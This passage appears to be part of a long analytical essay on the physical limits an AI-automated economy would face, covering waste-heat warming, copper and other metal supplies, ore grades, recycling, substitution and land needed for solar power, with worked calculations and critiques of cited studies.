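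*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) collects estimates of how much warming living things can tolerate. A rapid rise of about 6 °C might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. The table applies the same formula to these thresholds, counting only waste heat. Simple proportion becomes less reliable as warming increases.

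| Eventual warming | Power needed | Doublings from 20 TW | Years at 0.50 a year | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 °C | 510 TW | 4.7 | 6.5 | 142 |
| 3 °C | 1,800 TW | 6.5 | 9.0 | 199 |
| 6 °C | 3,700 TW | 7.5 | 10 | 229 |
| 12 °C | 7,300 TW | 8.5 | 12 | 260 |

Once waste heat becomes noticeable, rapid growth leaves little time to respond. If an economy grew at a rate of 0.50 a year, the warming from its waste heat would rise from 0.8 °C to 12 °C in about five years, which is less time than some countries take to approve a nuclear power station.

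The oceans would delay the warming only slightly. If energy use doubled every year and the heat first had to warm a layer of water averaging 50 metres deep over the whole Earth, the temperature would have risen by only about a fifth of the 0.8 °C when power use reached 510 TW. The rise would reach 0.8 °C about two years later, when power use would be nearly five times as high.

The slow start of an automated economy would matter more. In Binder's model of the transition, American electricity supply takes 6.6 years to double twice. If world energy use grew at that pace for its first two doublings and then doubled every year, it would reach 510 TW in a little over nine years, compared with under five if it doubled every year from the start. Those nine years would begin when machines became able to do nearly all the work, which may be a long way off.

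Consumer demand alone would not come close to these numbers. The blog post *limits to clean energy* (2008) puts the added heating at about a third of a watt per square metre if everyone used as much power as Americans do, but the result is about half that with current figures for population and American energy use. Serious global warming from waste heat would require an economy in which machines use energy mainly to build and run more machines.

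### Why solar power adds less heat

Fossil fuels and uranium hold energy that would otherwise stay underground for millions of years, so using them adds heat at the surface. Fusion would do the same with energy stored in seawater. Carbon-free power can therefore warm the planet if there is enough of it.

Wind and hydroelectric power add almost no heat overall, because friction would have turned the same moving air and water into heat anyway. Geothermal power adds some by bringing heat up from the Earth's interior sooner than it would have escaped naturally.

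Solar panels mostly redirect energy that was already arriving. Sunlight that falls on bare ground warms it on the spot, while a panel sends some of that energy down a wire to warm a factory instead. But panels are usually darker than the ground they cover, so less sunlight escapes back into space. The extra heat for each unit of electricity is

(reflectivity of the ground − reflectivity of the panel) / efficiency of the panel

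Suppose a solar panel reflects 10 per cent of sunlight and turns 20 per cent into electricity. For each unit of electricity, it adds 1.25 units of heat on pale desert that reflects 35 per cent of sunlight, and half a unit on farmland that reflects 20 per cent. A nuclear station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three units of heat for each unit of electricity, two at the station and one where the electricity is used.

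Balbi and Lingam get a lower figure. They estimate that solar power could add as little as 30 per cent as much heat as other energy sources. They compare the panels' reflectivity with that of the whole planet, including its clouds, and assume that the panels reflect nothing and convert all the light to electricity. They acknowledge that real panels would add more heat.

In the 510 TW example, replacing the reactors with desert solar farms that supplied the same electricity would cut the added heating from 1 watt per square metre to about 0.4. Putting the solar farms on farmland instead would cut it to about 0.2. Dark panels add the most heat in deserts, where machines would compete least with people. If energy use doubled every year, the heating would return to 1 watt per square metre in about one to three years, provided the builders could still find enough land.

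People could also offset the heat by making the Earth more reflective, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. Cancelling 1 watt per square metre would require reflecting another 0.3 per cent of incoming sunlight, and this extra reflection would have to grow as fast as energy use did. Balbi and Lingam list this as a possible response but note that it raises unsolved technical and political problems.

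For now, carbon dioxide is a far larger problem than waste heat. Balbi and Lingam put present waste heat at 0.04 watts per square metre and the heating from greenhouse gases at 2.7 watts. Waste heat escapes into space and stops accumulating once people stop producing it, while carbon dioxide from a power station keeps trapping heat for centuries after the station closes. An automated economy that ran on coal would severely damage the climate long before its waste heat mattered.

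### From Budyko to climate models

In a 1969 passage quoted by Balbi and Lingam, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote that if energy use kept growing as it had been, the heat people produced would be comparable with the energy coming from the Sun in less than two hundred years.

Llewellyn and Washington (1977), in *Regional and Global Aspects*, found that world energy use had grown by about 5.5 per cent a year over the previous quarter-century, with some slowing from the late 1960s. At that rate, it would have increased 13-fold between 1977 and 2025, but it increased less than threefold.

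Common Dreams (2009) recounts that the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson returned to the question after a 2007 seminar on climate change, treating the Earth as a spinning ball to which people keep adding energy. Balbi and Lingam summarise his 2008 result as about 10 °C of warming in 350 years if energy trends continue. According to *limits to clean energy*, his argument assumes that economic growth requires energy growth and that a healthy economy grows by at least 1 per cent a year. The physics is hard to dispute, so the result depends mainly on whether those assumptions hold for centuries.

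Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, uses a growth rate of 2.3 per cent because it multiplies energy use by ten each century. At that rate the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, cites his estimate that human energy use would match the entire output of the Sun in the year 3410. These calculations are best read as showing that energy growth on Earth has to stop, without predicting when.

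Flanner and colleagues used a climate model to project the warming caused by waste heat. They distributed each country's energy use according to where its people lived, released the heat into the model's lowest layer of air, and ran the model until temperatures settled. Counting only non-renewable energy, they estimated worldwide heating of 0.03 watts per square metre in 2005, and projected 0.06 in 2040 and 0.19 in 2100. Whole continents warmed by 0.4 to 0.9 °C in the 2100 scenario, but the 2005 and 2040 scenarios showed no clear effect at the continental scale.

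The effect was much stronger in crowded areas. In 2005 the heating averaged 0.68 watts per square metre in western Europe, and a separate study that Flanner and colleagues cite found 4.2 in the Netherlands. The model showed significant warming wherever heating exceeded 3 watts per square metre. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* adds that waste heat in the United States and western Europe was up to 40 per cent of the local heating from carbon dioxide. People living near a large cluster of automated factories could therefore have a serious heat problem decades before the global average rose noticeably.

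Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013), in *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming*, argue that concentrated heat from populated regions could also change temperatures far away by disturbing atmospheric circulation. They offer this as a plausible explanation for warmer winters in parts of Asia and North America, but it is much less certain than the local warming.

Balbi and Lingam's equation gives only 0.3 °C of warming for each watt per square metre, compared with 0.8 °C in the calculation above, because it leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. They test the equation by entering the heating for western Europe and the United States in 2100, and get 0.36 °C, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 °C in Flanner's climate model results. But winds carry much of a region's heat elsewhere, so an equation for the whole planet could match a regional result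 by luck. The test is therefore weak evidence that feedbacks make little difference.

### Recent papers on AI and planetary heat

Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth could reach 100 °C in 67 years, which they call the Kelvin limit. They assume that all human energy use grows by 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of data centres. But data centres use only a small fraction of that energy, and the numbers of cars, furnaces and boilers are not growing nearly as fast.

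If the calculation started from data centres' actual electricity use, the date would be 40 years later, more than a century from now. From the same starting point, data centres would reach 510 TW in about 60 years. Both estimates still depend on data centres growing by 15 per cent every year for generations.

Two smaller problems in Nachtrieb and Smith's calculations partly offset each other. They leave out the greenhouse effect, so their equation starts with the Earth at about −18 °C instead of its actual 15 °C. Correcting this would bring the boiling date forward by four or five years. They also say AI could use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but this would be true only if other demand stopped growing. If it kept growing at nearly 3 per cent, the date would be closer to 2059.

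Boiling is also an odd threshold because, as *The Kelvin Limit* notes, people would die long before the oceans boiled. In the paper's own simulation, fusion keeps up with rising demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200, more than a century after the oceans would boil according to the 67-year estimate. The simulation evidently does not let heat slow the economy. These objections don't affect the formula itself, which shows how quickly exponential growth would reach any fixed limit.

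Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, predict that heat will become the main constraint on AI within decades. They write the world's total heat output as

total = present output − heat saved by AI + heat produced by AI

and argue that the total must stay below an absolute limit, beyond which ecosystems collapse. They never say what the limit is. They also claim that the Earth is already losing heat at close to its maximum capacity, which misunderstands the physics. The Earth has no such maximum, because a warmer planet radiates more. The danger lies in how warm it would have to get.

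*Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) also lists heat among the barriers to AI, and calls carbon-free energy a temporary remedy because further growth would still warm the atmosphere. This is right about nuclear power but exaggerated for solar. The paper also claims that producing terabytes of knowledge would take a huge amount of energy even at Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit. At room temperature, erasing a terabyte at that limit takes about 23 billionths of a joule. Real computing takes vastly more operations, but the limit still allows enormous gains in energy efficiency.

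*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues, by contrast, that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century because the economy is so far from them. This is convincing for limits such as the speed of light, but the limit set by waste heat is much closer. If energy use kept pace with an economy growing by 30 per cent a year, it would reach 510 TW in about 12 years. The economy could physically grow past that point, and machines that tolerate heat might keep expanding production while people and other species suffered.

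### Efficiency and rebound

Better efficiency delays these dates, but the delay is shorter when the economy grows faster. If every machine suddenly needed a tenth of the energy, energy use would return to its old level in about a century at 2.3 per cent annual growth, and in just over three years if it doubled annually.

Steady efficiency gains can do more to slow the rise in energy use, if they are fast enough compared with growth. If output grows by 2.3 per cent a year and the energy needed for each unit falls by 1 per cent a year, energy use takes 255 years to reach 510 TW, instead of 142. But if output doubles every year, even a 10 per cent annual fall in the energy needed for each unit extends the time only from 4.7 years to 5.5.

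These calculations assume that efficiency does not affect how much people produce. But a machine that uses less energy is cheaper to run, so people may run it more. Economists call this the rebound effect. When the effect is so large that better efficiency increases total energy use, it is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

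If energy is the only cost of a service, a simple formula shows when this happens:

change in energy use = (gain in efficiency)^(η − 1)

Here η is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. Suppose efficiency doubles, so that the service costs half as much. If η is 0.5, people use 41 per cent more of the service and 29 per cent less energy. If η is 1, energy use stays the same. If η is 1.5, energy use rises by 41 per cent, bringing waste heat closer to the limit. Most services have costs besides energy, so the price falls by less than half and the rebound is smaller.

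AI looks like a case of strong rebound, because data centres use more electricity every year even though each AI task needs far less than it used to. But AI has also become much more capable, so demand would have grown even without the efficiency gains. Zhu and Zhu treat the Jevons paradox as practically certain but offer no data on its size.

AI could save energy by calculating better routes for ships. More than 40,000 large ships are at sea at any time, and the calculations would take very little electricity compared with the fuel they saved. But a shipping company that saved money on fuel might lower its prices and carry more cargo, which would reduce the energy savings.

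Rebound could be stronger in an automated economy, because the owners would reinvest what they saved. If each factory needed fewer power stations, they could use the spare steel and machinery to build more factories. In Binder's model, expected cost reductions for solar panels and batteries between 2023 and 2035 raise the growth rate from 0.37 to 0.49 a year. Energy use would then grow 25-fold in 6.6 years rather than 8.8. Efficiency gains that cut the cost of powering each factory by the same amount would have a similar effect on growth, though each factory would also use less energy.

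A cap on total heat would prevent rebound from cancelling the savings. Zhu and Zhu propose capping the world's heat output at its present level, which seems needlessly strict because present waste heat causes only about 0.03 °C of warming. A looser cap could work if governments agreed on one. Markets would not impose a cap, because factory owners pay for fuel but not for the heat they release. Energy could therefore be cheap and plentiful while the heat from using it made parts of the Earth unlivable.

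## Metals and minerals

The in-use stock is the metal in buildings, cables and machines at any one time. Recyclers can recover this metal, unlike burnt fuel, but an economy with ten times as many machines would need about ten times as much copper in use, unless engineers found ways to use less. Most of that copper would have to come from mines.

### Why reserves do not give an exhaustion date

Reserves are the metal that companies could mine profitably at current prices with current methods. Resources also include metal that might become minable later. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses US Geological Survey figures that put copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and identified resources at about 2.1 billion. Estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 to 6 billion. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year.

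Copper reserves equal 43 years of output, but copper will not run out then, because reserves include only the deposits that companies have already shown to be worth mining. Proving a deposit requires drilling, and a company with 30 years of work ahead has little reason to pay for more of it. In the early 1970s copper reserves were about 300 million tonnes, and miners have since extracted roughly twice that.

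The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it assumes constant output. If output doubled every year, present reserves would last just under five years, and 5.5 billion tonnes of resources would last about seven and a half.

The number of years that reserves would last at present output doesn't show which metals would be hardest to supply. Rare-earth reserves would last more than 230 years and iron reserves only 76, but a tenfold increase in output would be much easier to achieve for iron.

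### Ore grade and the amount of rock

Ore grade is the share of metal in the rock that miners process. A tonne of copper takes 100 tonnes of ore at a grade of 1 per cent and 200 tonnes at 0.5 per cent, if the mill recovers all of it. The general formula is

ore per tonne of metal = 1 / (grade × share recovered)

The geologist Brian Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, describes a typical open-pit mine whose ore is 0.7 per cent copper. The mill recovers 80 per cent of that copper, and miners move 2.5 tonnes of waste rock for each tonne of ore, so they move about 625 tonnes of rock to produce one tonne of copper. If the ore contained half as much copper, they would have to move 1,250 tonnes.

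The total cost of the metal rises by less, because the mill turns both rich and poor ore into a concentrate with about 30 per cent copper, so smelting costs the same. In Skinner's example, halving the grade would raise the total energy needed by about 60 per cent. The increase can be larger, because the mill often has to grind poor ores more finely. Binder assumes that the capital needed for mining doubles each time the grade halves.

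### Skinner's mineralogical barrier

To separate copper from ore, a mill crushes the rock until grains of a copper mineral come loose, then floats them away from the rest. Ordinary rock has no such grains. Its copper atoms take the place of similar-sized atoms inside crystals of common minerals such as mica, so extracting them would require breaking down the whole crystal chemically.

Skinner argued that most scarce metals form their own minerals only at concentrations of about 0.1 per cent or more, which are almost never found in ordinary rock. He estimated that 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of each scarce metal in the crust is in ore minerals. Once that was gone, miners' costs would jump suddenly, which he called the mineralogical barrier. The table converts his energy figures to metric units.

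| Source of copper | Gigajoules per tonne of copper |
|---|---|
| Ore, 0.7% copper | 123 |
| Ore, 0.1% copper | 580 |
| Ordinary rock, if it contained 0.1% copper | 5,700 |
| Ordinary rock, 0.01% copper | 56,000 |

The third row is hypothetical, since Skinner thought large bodies of ordinary rock always contained less than 0.1 per cent copper. Crossing the barrier therefore means going from the second row to the fourth, a hundredfold increase. Producing today's 23 million tonnes of copper a year from ordinary rock would take about 1,300 exajoules, roughly twice the world's current total energy use.

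Skinner extrapolated these figures for ordinary rock from the energy needed to extract aluminium compounds from clay, assuming that copper in mica would behave similarly. Binder gives a range of 100 to 1,000 times for the jump in energy required. The barrier would not apply to iron or aluminium, which form minerals of their own in many common rocks.

### How much copper a larger economy would need

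Binder estimates that people have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper and that nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the economy would therefore take another 800 million tonnes. Miners would have to use ore with a grade of about 0.37 per cent, compared with an average of 0.5 per cent today, and would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne. In an economy five times the present size, the grade would fall to 0.25 per cent and miners would need 2.0 times as much capital per tonne as today. At ten times the present size, the grade would be 0.15 per cent and they would need 3.3 times as much.

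The tenfold estimate is the weakest. Binder says only that the total mined would exceed 5 billion tonnes, but by his own rule it would be 8 billion. Of that, 7.2 billion has yet to be mined, which is more than the estimated total resources. His rule probably overstates the need, because other estimates put the share of copper still in use closer to two-thirds. On those estimates, a tenfold stock would require about 4.8 billion tonnes of new copper, which would still use up most of the resources, including undiscovered deposits. So an economy that used copper as today's does would reach the barrier after three or four doublings. Binder accepts that his smooth cost curve probably stops holding at about this point.

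The speed of mining would be a problem much sooner. At present output, mining 800 million tonnes takes 35 years. Doubling the stock in 14 months, which matches Binder's adjusted growth rate of 0.59 a year, would require about 30 times that output. The fastest-growing economy would need somewhat less at first, because it would expand heavy industry and leave out much of the rest.

A new copper mine takes an average of 17 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global's *'Substantial Shortfall' in Copper Supply Widens as the Race for AI* (2026). An economy growing at 0.59 a year would become about 23,000 times as large in that time, so it could not sustain this rate unless mines opened far faster. Machines that drill and build around the clock could shorten the delay, but part of it comes from permits, lawsuits and local opposition, which better machinery would not remove.

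### Iron, aluminium, nickel, dysprosium and iridium

The table gives Binder's estimates of how much more mining capital each tonne of metal would need as the economy grew, if technology and the mix of materials stayed the same.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Building mines and transport |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Electricity for smelting |
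| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Falling grades |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Very little rich ore |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Mixed with other rare earths |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Tiny output from a few places |

The richest iron ores are only about twice as rich as the poorest, so costs would not rise steeply once miners had exhausted the best deposits. Aluminium makes up 8 per cent of the Earth's crust, but smelting a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so any lasting shortage would come from a lack of electricity.

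Manufacturers add dysprosium to strong magnets so that motors can run at high temperatures. Dysprosium occurs with other rare earths in fixed proportions, and a miner may have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of them to get one tonne of it. An automated economy could process that much and discard the surplus, but this would add to the cost.

Iridium is far scarcer. The world produces 7 or 8 tonnes a year, and one type of equipment for making hydrogen needs about 400 kilograms per gigawatt. A year's output would be enough for only about 19 gigawatts, even if iridium had no other uses. Another type of equipment makes hydrogen without iridium.

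Iridium and cobalt are by-products of mining other metals, so their supply responds slowly to prices. If a copper mine earns 5 per cent of its income from cobalt, a doubling of the cobalt price raises its income by only 5 per cent, which hardly justifies expanding the mine. Many of the minor metals used in chips and weapons also come from copper, zinc and lead smelters, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026).

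At present, government restrictions limit the supply of some of these metals more than geology does. The IEA reports that Chinese export controls have made gallium and dysprosium about five times as expensive in Europe as in China. The price of cobalt rose by around 130 per cent, largely because the Democratic Republic of the Congo limited exports. A country that built few machines of its own could lose its supply even if there were enough ore in the ground.

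### Why costlier mining barely slows Binder's economy

Binder tested what would happen if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital for the same output. The economy's growth rate fell only from 0.788 to 0.751 a year. A simple formula fits that row of his results:

growth rate = 0.788 / (1 + 0.0026 × (m − 1))

Here m is the multiple of present capital needs, and 0.0026 is roughly the share of all capital that these mines use. Because that share is so small, even a 20-fold rise in the mines' capital needs would add only about 5 per cent to the total.

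Being unable to get a metal at any price would be a more serious problem than having to pay a high price for it, but the model cannot represent such a shortage. In the model, miners can extract any amount of copper if they buy enough equipment. The model omits limits on the amount of ore, the search for new deposits, and the land needed for mines and their waste. The test also increases only the equipment and buildings that poorer ore requires, not the fuel, electricity, acid or water.

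These omissions matter most beyond the barrier. If the formula is extended to a hundredfold increase in capital, it gives a growth rate of about 0.63, which is still fast. For a thousandfold increase, it gives about 0.22. But the formula leaves out the 1,300 exajoules a year needed to extract copper from ordinary rock, even at today's copper output.

For the first few doublings, Binder's conclusion seems sound. He expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital and iron mines about 1.5 times, which together would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. That estimate may be too high, because manufacturers would switch to cheaper materials, which his model does not account for.

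### What prices should do if a metal is running out

A mine owner can sell a tonne of copper now and invest the profit, or leave the copper in the ground and sell it later. In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling showed that, in a competitive market, the owner is indifferent between the two only if the profit on a tonne grows at the rate of interest. If extraction costs stay at c, today's price is p, and the interest rate is r, the price after t years is

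c + (p − c)(1 + r)^t

Suppose copper sells for $10,000 a tonne and costs $6,000 to extract. At 5 per cent interest, the $4,000 profit grows to about $7,900 in 14 years, so the price rises to about $13,900.

In a fast-growing automated economy, investors might earn 50 per cent a year by building factories. Mine owners would then leave copper in the ground only if they expected the profit from selling it to grow as fast, which would take the price in the example to about $36,000 in five years. Owners who expected slower growth would rush to sell, which would lower the early price. Metals could therefore be cheap at first and then rise in price very quickly, with little warning.

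Metal prices don't follow Hotelling's rule closely. The rule assumes that owners know how much metal exists and that extraction costs stay the same, but companies find new deposits and invent better equipment. A metal could therefore become scarcer while its price stayed steady, if extraction costs were falling.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on the prices of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich expected population growth to raise their inflation-adjusted prices over ten years, and Simon expected the prices to fall. Ehrlich lost and sent Simon a cheque. By 1990 there were over 800 million more people, but the average price had fallen by 36 per cent, according to Human Progress, a website sympathetic to Simon's views.

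Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, checked the same metals from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets. In their analysis, according to Human Progress, he would have won in 61 per cent of ten-year periods and 59 per cent of 25-year periods.

Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start. Kirchner attributes this largely to China's rapid growth in the 2000s and the war in Ukraine. Marketplace (2025) reports that Oxford University researcher Hannah Ritchie found little change in the prices of the five metals over the past century.

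These results are consistent. If a price rises by 10 per cent in each of two decades and falls by 17 per cent in the third, Ehrlich wins two bets out of three, but the price ends about where it began. The 1980s were one of the decades when prices fell, so Simon's victory is weak evidence about scarcity.

The history of copper is much stronger evidence for Simon's side. Since 1900 average ore grades have fallen from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so miners process four times as much rock for each tonne of copper. Yearly output has grown more than 40-fold, yet copper costs less than it did in 1900, after inflation. But engineers had over a century to improve their methods. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a 40-fold increase would take just over six years. AI might speed up mining research too, though new methods would still have to be tested in real mines.

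### Copper forecasts and AI demand

S&P Global expects copper demand to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, when it expects supply to fall 10 million tonnes short. The study's sponsors include the mining companies BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan, the commodity trader Trafigura, and Google. S&P Global says it is solely responsible for the analysis, but mining companies would gain if the forecast persuaded governments to approve mines faster.

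The IEA, which has no commercial interest in mining, also expects a shortage. Based on the projects now planned, it estimates that mines will fall about 25 per cent short of requirements in 2035. Its estimate a year earlier was 30 per cent, and it fell mainly because of new projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. The IEA's demand forecast is lower than S&P Global's, at about 35 million tonnes in 2040, according to the Mining.com article *Acid test* (2026). Combined with S&P Global's supply forecast, that demand would leave a shortage of about 3 million tonnes in 2040 instead of 10 million.

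A projected gap of this kind can't happen, because people can't use more copper than is available. The price would rise until some buyers stopped buying copper or switched to other materials and some miners opened new pits.

AI accounts for a small part of the copper demand in either forecast. Power grids, electric cars and ordinary construction account for more. S&P Global expects AI infrastructure to add 2 million tonnes by 2040, about a seventh of the total increase, according to The Energy Year's *S&P* (2026). The IEA estimates that AI data centres will need 250,000 to 550,000 tonnes a year by 2030, at most 2 per cent of demand, according to The Deep Dive's *IEA Warns Copper Supply to Face 30% Deficit by 2035*.

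S&P Global's estimate for humanoid robots is closer to the economy Binder describes. A billion robots in operation by 2040 would require about 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year, or 6 per cent of present demand. Some forecasters expect as many as 10 billion robots, which would require 16 million tonnes a year at the same rate. These figures seem to cover only the robots themselves. The power lines and factories the robots built would need much more copper.

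Copper reached a record of nearly $15,000 a tonne in September 2026. It then fell by 16 per cent in November as the dollar strengthened and investors sold shares linked to AI, according to Investing News Network's *Copper's Sharpest Monthly Decline Since 2011* (2026). The amount of copper in the ground hadn't changed, so neither price is a good measure of depletion. Prices swing like this because mines can't adjust their output quickly, which would also be true in an automated economy until machines could open mines faster.

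### Recycling a growing stock

Recycling provides little metal to an economy that is growing fast, because today's scrap comes from the smaller economy of the past. If products last T years, demand grows by a fraction g each year, and recyclers recover a share s of the metal, then

share of demand met by scrap = s / (1 + g)^T

Suppose products last 30 years and recyclers recover 60 per cent of the copper in them. If demand for copper is constant, scrap meets 60 per cent of it. If demand grows by 3 per cent a year, scrap meets 25 per cent. If demand doubled every year, scrap would meet less than a billionth of it, and still under 2 per cent if products lasted only five years.

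Recycling becomes much more useful once growth stops. If recyclers recovered 90 per cent of the metal each time, each tonne mined would eventually supply a total of ten tonnes for making products, counting both its first use and every reuse.

For the key energy minerals as a group, the IEA expects recycling to rise from around 10 per cent today to nearly 20 per cent by 2040. S&P Global expects copper scrap to grow from 4 million to 10 million tonnes a year, and still projects a shortage after counting this increase.

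Machine owners could also buy metal that people already own. Copper in use today equals more than 20 years of mine output, and it is far purer than any ore. Most people would sell an old car or a disused cable if the price were high enough. Thieves already strip cable from railways and street lights when copper is expensive, so a very high price could lead to thefts that leave some towns without power or trains, even if nobody outbid those towns for copper.

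### Aluminium wire and deep-sea nodules

Aluminium conducts electricity 61 per cent as well as copper for the same thickness, but weighs a third as much. A thicker aluminium wire can therefore carry the same current as a copper one at about half the weight. On 3 December 2026, copper traded at up to $12,567 a tonne and aluminium at $2,816, according to the German market report *Kupferpreis*. At those prices, the aluminium for a cable cost about a ninth as much as the copper.

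Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Manufacturers still prefer copper where space is tight, because an aluminium motor or transformer is about 1.3 times as large as a copper one. Aluminium joints also need more care. Buyers would accept these drawbacks and switch if copper became expensive enough. Smelting enough aluminium to replace a year's copper output would take about 170 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly a third of what data centres used in 2025.

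Other substitutes perform worse. Magnets made without rare earths store about a tenth as much energy as rare-earth magnets, so motors that use them have to be bulkier or weaker.

Where nobody switches to a substitute, mining poorer ore takes more energy and produces more waste. Binder cites a study of Chilean copper mines in which ore grades fell by 25 per cent between 2003 and 2013 while energy use rose by 46 per cent. If the world produced ten times as much copper from ore of half the present grade, mills would have to crush 20 times as much rock. Most of it would end up as wet, finely ground waste behind dams, which take up land and can poison rivers when they fail.

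Miners might also collect polymetallic nodules, which are metal-rich lumps of rock on the deep-sea floor. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific contains an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the world's reserves on land, and more than four times the land reserves of cobalt. It also holds 230 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of what Binder's first doubling would require. Nodules hold copper within other minerals, much as ordinary rock does. Based on Skinner's figures, extracting it would take about as much energy as using ore with 0.1 per cent copper, although nickel and cobalt would help pay for the work. No company had mined nodules commercially as of 2025, because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its rules.

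### Absence, high prices or delay

Iron and aluminium ores are plentiful, so people would mostly face delays in getting these metals. Steel would become expensive only while demand grew faster than companies could build mines, railways and furnaces. Aluminium could stay expensive for longer if automated production kept pushing up the price of electricity.

Copper and nickel would probably become expensive and stay expensive as miners moved to poorer ore. Buyers could still get copper, because aluminium would replace it in many uses before ordinary rock became the main source. Suppose a new house contains 200 kilograms of copper, which costs $2,500 at $12,500 a tonne. A fivefold price rise would add $10,000, which would hurt a poor family but is a small part of the price of most houses. The IEA puts copper and similar materials at 10 to 15 per cent of the price of power cables and transformers,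 so a fivefold rise could make that equipment 40 to 60 per cent more expensive. The effect would be worst in countries that have yet to build most of their grids.

Iridium, dysprosium and some by-product metals could become unavailable to buyers in some countries, at least for a few years. Those buyers would have to go without certain products or accept worse ones. Where the metal is still for sale, a high price matters little to consumers. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car.

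None of these outcomes would by itself deprive people of food or shelter. Because machines are made of metal, a severe shortage would slow the growth of the machine economy before it threatened anyone's survival. Metal production could affect food more seriously through its use of sulphuric acid, which fertiliser factories also need. Over 15 per cent of newly mined copper comes from ore that producers dissolve in acid. After the Strait of Hormuz effectively closed in February 2026, cutting off much of the world's seaborne sulphur, China restricted acid exports and costs rose for both miners and fertiliser makers. Acid prices were falling again by late November, according to finanzen.at's *Copper price erases Nvidia rebound as investors steer clear of metals* (2026). But if copper producers needed many times as much acid, they could outbid fertiliser makers for it long before anyone ran out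 of copper.

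## Land for power plants, factories and food

Machines could reduce the food supply more directly by occupying farmland. About 130 million square kilometres of the Earth's land is free of permanent ice. Farmers use about 48 million of that, a third of it for crops and the rest for grazing. Another 28 million is desert, bare rock or sand. Towns and cities cover about 1 million.

### Land for each source of electricity

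If an automated economy ran on sunlight, most of the land it needed would probably go to power stations. *Land-use intensity of electricity production and tomorrow's energy landscape* (Lovering, Swain and colleagues, 2022) compares the electricity that power stations generate with the land they and their fuel supplies occupy. The table converts the paper's medians into power density, the average power produced per square metre of land. The last column shows the land needed to produce 20 TW, about the rate at which people now use energy of all kinds.

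| Source | Watts per square metre | Square kilometres for 20 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1,600 | 12,000 |
| Wind, counting only turbine bases and roads | 88 | 230,000 |
| Natural gas, counting only wells, pipes, roads and plants | 28 | 720,000 |
| Coal | 11 | 1.8 million |
| Solar farms | 5.7 | 3.5 million |
| Wind, counting the whole site | 0.95 | 21 million |
| Trees grown for fuel | 0.2 | 100 million |

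Wind appears twice because farmers can plough or graze animals between the turbines. Lovering and colleagues prefer averages to medians for large totals. Using averages would double the nuclear figure and nearly triple the figure for trees.

Generating the world's electricity takes up about 720,000 square kilometres of land, and hydroelectric reservoirs account for 80 per cent of that. Power stations therefore compete very little with farms at present.

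### Solar farms at 8 watts per square metre

Estimates of how much power solar farms produce per square metre vary partly because people disagree about what to count as the site. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, measured 736 American plants on satellite images. They counted only the ground that the rows of panels and nearby electrical equipment occupy, which gives 11 to 13 watts per square metre. At one plant in Nevada, the panels occupied only 69 per cent of the leased land. If that were typical, the figure for whole sites would be about 8 or 9 watts per square metre.

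According to Academic Jobs, a study of 719 solar plants in the western United States found an average output of 6.9 watts per square metre, counting the land taken up by fences, access roads and buffer zones. pv magazine (2025) gives 24.7 for the same study, but that figure is rated capacity, which the plants reach only in strong sunlight. *Synergies and trade-offs of multi-use solar landscapes* (Merheb, Macknick and colleagues, 2025) uses 5.8. *Global land and solar energy relationships for sustainability* reports that large plants worldwide need 409 square metres for each gigawatt-hour they produce over their lifetime, or about 9 watts per square metre if they last 30 years.

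A figure of 8 is therefore reasonable, within a range of about 5 to 13. The area needed is

area = power / power density

so 1 TW takes 10^12 / 8 square metres, or 125,000 square kilometres.

| Average power | At 5.4 watts per square metre | At 8 | At 12.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 185,000 km² | 125,000 km² | 79,000 km² |
| 20 TW | 3.7 million km² | 2.5 million km² | 1.6 million km² |
| 500 TW | 93 million km² | 62.5 million km² | 40 million km² |

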